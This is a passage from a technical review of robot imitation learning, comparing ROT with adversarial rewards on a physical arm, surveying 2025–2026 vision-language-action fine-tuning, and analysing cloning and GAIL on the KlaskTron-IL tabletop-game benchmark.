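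The real method compares image features from a neural network, so the reward can still change as that network learns. To slow this down, Haldar and colleagues calculate the reward with a copy of the network and update the copy only every 20,000 steps. If they kept this setting on the robot, the reward never changed during the hour of practice.

They also had to keep the cloned policy from getting worse as soon as practice began, a problem Orsini and colleagues had seen when the critic was untrained. ROT adds a cloning term to the policy's objective and adjusts the term's weight automatically. The weight is the share of stored states in which the critic scores the cloned policy's action higher than the current policy's, so it shrinks as the current policy improves.

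For the comparison, Haldar and colleagues built an adversarial version that started from the same cloned policy and used the same cloning term, but took its reward from DAC, an off-policy variant of GAIL. They tested each method on 14 tasks, with 20 starting positions per task.

| Method | Physical practice | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | 36.1% |
| Adversarial version | 1 hour | 14.6% |
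| ROT | 1 hour | 90.1% |

This is unusually direct evidence about the discriminator, because the adversarial version and ROT had the same data, time and starting policy. After an hour of adversarial practice, the arm performed worse than the cloned policy it started from. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning early in training. In their simulated tests, plain DAC needed at least 400,000 steps to reach 90% of the expert's performance, even on tasks where it was ROT's strongest rival, while the physical arm had only 6,000 steps. The result therefore shows that the discriminator was a poor choice for an hour's practice, but leaves open whether it would have worked with more. On one simulated task, pushing an object with a Fetch robot, DAC reached 90% of the expert's performance in about half as many steps as ROT.

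The comparison with cloning is less fair, because one demonstration shows the task from a single starting position and the tests used 20. Zhu and colleagues' operator recorded 30 demonstrations in under half an hour, so a policy cloned from an hour's worth of demonstrations would have been a more useful baseline.

ROT did much worse at pressing a switch and at the hardest version of inserting a peg. Haldar and colleagues suspect that success and failure looked too similar in the camera images for these tasks, since a peg behind the box looks much like a peg inside it. Any reward based on the same images would have this problem.

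### Discriminators and success classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work on arms still uses GAIL's loss. *Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* (2025) derives the reward for a soft arm from a discriminator with a gradient penalty. An operator provided the demonstrations by controlling the real arm remotely, because existing simulators handled confined spaces poorly. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) describes GAIL as effective for complex manipulation such as pick-and-place and assembly. This assessment is more favourable than the controlled comparison on the xArm would suggest.

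Much of the attention has moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains that engineers can fine-tune such a model for a particular task by training it to match expert actions or by letting it practise. The first method is behavioural cloning, usually applied to several actions at a time.

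When these models practise, the reward tends to measure success at the task rather than resemblance to an expert. *USER* (2026), a system for training on physical robots, accepts rewards from written rules, people or a learned classifier, depending on the task. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model on recordings of real robots to judge their attempts. It also learns a model of the environment from the robot's successes and failures and uses that model to generate extra practice data. It reports an 11.6% improvement over its baseline on physical manipulation tasks.

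*IG-RFT* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how much practice can help. On four long tasks with a physical robot, a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations succeeded 18.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning from stored data raised this to 40.0%, and the full method, which adds practice under human supervision, reached 85.0%. The gap is consistent with cloning struggling on long tasks, but the full method also used shaped rewards and a person's help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

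Asking the expert can also be more practical than it was with earlier systems. *USER* includes HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. With HG-DAgger, a vision-language-action model reached 96% success on a short pick-and-place task in about 30 minutes, using about 200 new samples. A team with an operator beside the robot may therefore have little reason to infer a reward.

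### A game robot with a fitted motor model

*KlaskTron-IL* tests cloning and GAIL on Klask, a two-player tabletop game. Each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A player also loses a point if their own peg falls into their goal. On the robot, two motorised gantries move the magnets, and an overhead camera tracks the pegs and the ball. The policy receives the positions and velocities of the pegs and ball as 12 numbers and issues a velocity command 50 times a second. The benchmark leaves out the small magnetic obstacles of the full game.

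All the training took place in simulation. The simulator reproduces the friction and delay of the real motors with a neural network fitted to measurements of them. Those measurements covered commands of up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, so the simulated motors are reliable only within that range.

The demonstrations came from two sources. People played on the physical machine for 27 minutes, which produced about 80,000 time steps, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played against itself in simulation for 5 million steps. This "expert" policy wins only 10% of games against a recreational human player.

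The human recordings don't include motor commands, so the benchmark reconstructs each action from the change in the peg's position. An imitation policy given the peg's velocity can predict that action almost perfectly without learning how to play. The researchers therefore set the velocity inputs to zero when training clones.

### More data without better play

A policy cloned from the human data learned to follow the ball, but its peg ended up at the edges of the board, where the human players rarely went. After a collision pushed the peg into an unfamiliar position, the peg drifted to the wall and the policy did not recover.

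The researchers then trained clones on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps of the simulated expert's play, with five training runs at each size. With more data, the clones better predicted the expert's actions on held-out data, explaining 44%, 57%, 62% and 67% of the variation. Their results in the game did not improve. At every size, the clones' goal difference was about 0.015 per episode worse than the expert's, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

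The clones' predictions improved but their play did not, which is the pattern compounding error would produce. Similarly, extra laps by the human in the kart game did not reduce the falls. Compounding error may not be the explanation here, because the opponent also affects which states the policy reaches, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects. All the clones used the same small network, with two layers of 64 units, so the play of clones with a different design might not level off in the same way.

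### Stable training and passive play

GAIL was trained for about 5 million steps. To keep training stable, the researchers froze the discriminator whenever it correctly classified more than 75% of the learner's samples, and gave extra weight to goals. Training did not diverge, and the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. But the policy became passive and stayed near the centre of its area.

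The table compares GAIL with the clone trained on human data. An episode lasts at most five seconds.

| | Clone against itself | GAIL against itself | GAIL against clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals scored per episode | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| Episodes ending with the player's peg in its own goal | 15.7% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| Episodes reaching the time limit | 47.2% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Average episode length | 2.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.6 s |

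GAIL scored slightly more per episode than the clone and, because its episodes were shorter, about 60% more per minute. It also put its peg in its own goal about 80% more often per minute. Neither difference is good evidence about the methods in general, because each column describes a single trained policy. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times, with 1,000 episodes each, but did not repeat the training, and adversarial training can vary widely between runs.

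To find out what the discriminator had learned, they took recorded expert transitions, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored each version. The logit fell consistently as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that the expert stays close to the ball. But the logit only ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to D between 0.50 and 0.52. With the original GAIL reward, moving from the farthest position to the nearest would raise the reward per step from 0.69 to 0.74. The policy did not use this difference.

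The researchers suggest that such a probe could still help someone write a reward by hand. The reward they used to train the expert already included a term for closeness to the ball.

### Full speed on almost every step

The weak reward may not have caused the poor play, because GAIL's policy and the expert had different speed limits. The expert could command at most 0.2 metres per second in each direction, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0. GAIL's policy issued commands at exactly its limit on 99.65% of steps.

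The commands were five times larger than any in the motor measurements, so GAIL trained with simulated motors whose response to commands of that size nobody had checked. The discriminator could also easily recognise the learner by the size of its commands, regardless of how it played. The researchers acknowledge that this confounds their result. They present the distance test as an analysis of what the discriminator responds to, not as an explanation of the failure or a fundamental limitation of GAIL.

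Command size may not be the full explanation. By the end of training, a discriminator that labelled every command above 0.2 as the learner's would have been right almost every time, yet the actual discriminator's reported accuracy was only 55–60%. Freezing the discriminator may have kept it from using the cue fully. The learner also controls its own speed, unlike the position of a block it never touches, so a working reinforcement learning algorithm should have learned to slow down if large commands had received clearly lower rewards.

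The distance test used the expert's transitions, which contain only small commands, so it cannot show whether command size caused the passive play. Retraining GAIL with the expert's limit of 0.2 would be more informative. If the new policy still played passively, command size could not be the cause. The policy would also stay within the range where the simulated motors are reliable.

In another of the benchmark's experiments, policies learned from a task reward, starting from either a clone or random weights. When only goals were rewarded, the share of episodes that ended with the policy's peg in its own goal was 34% with the random start and 13% with the cloned start. This difference was not statistically clear, and most of it came from two of the five randomly started runs, which failed badly. With a more detailed reward, the cloned start had no detectable effect.

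### What ran on the physical board

GAIL's policy never ran on the robot. The only imitation policy that did was the clone trained on 5 million steps, and its commands were limited to 0.2 metres per second. The clone and the expert each played the same human opponent, for 7.3 minutes in total.

The clone's behaviour changed less between simulation and hardware than the expert's did, with a normalised difference of 0.05 against 0.15. But the clone engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert and took longer to return to it after losing contact. The slowest tenth of its returns took more than 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the expert. This slow recovery matches the weakness the researchers had seen in simulated clones.

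Both policies moved their pegs at about half the speed the simulator predicted for the same commands. The fitted motor model was therefore inaccurate even within the range of its measurements, and its predictions for commands five times larger are even less trustworthy.
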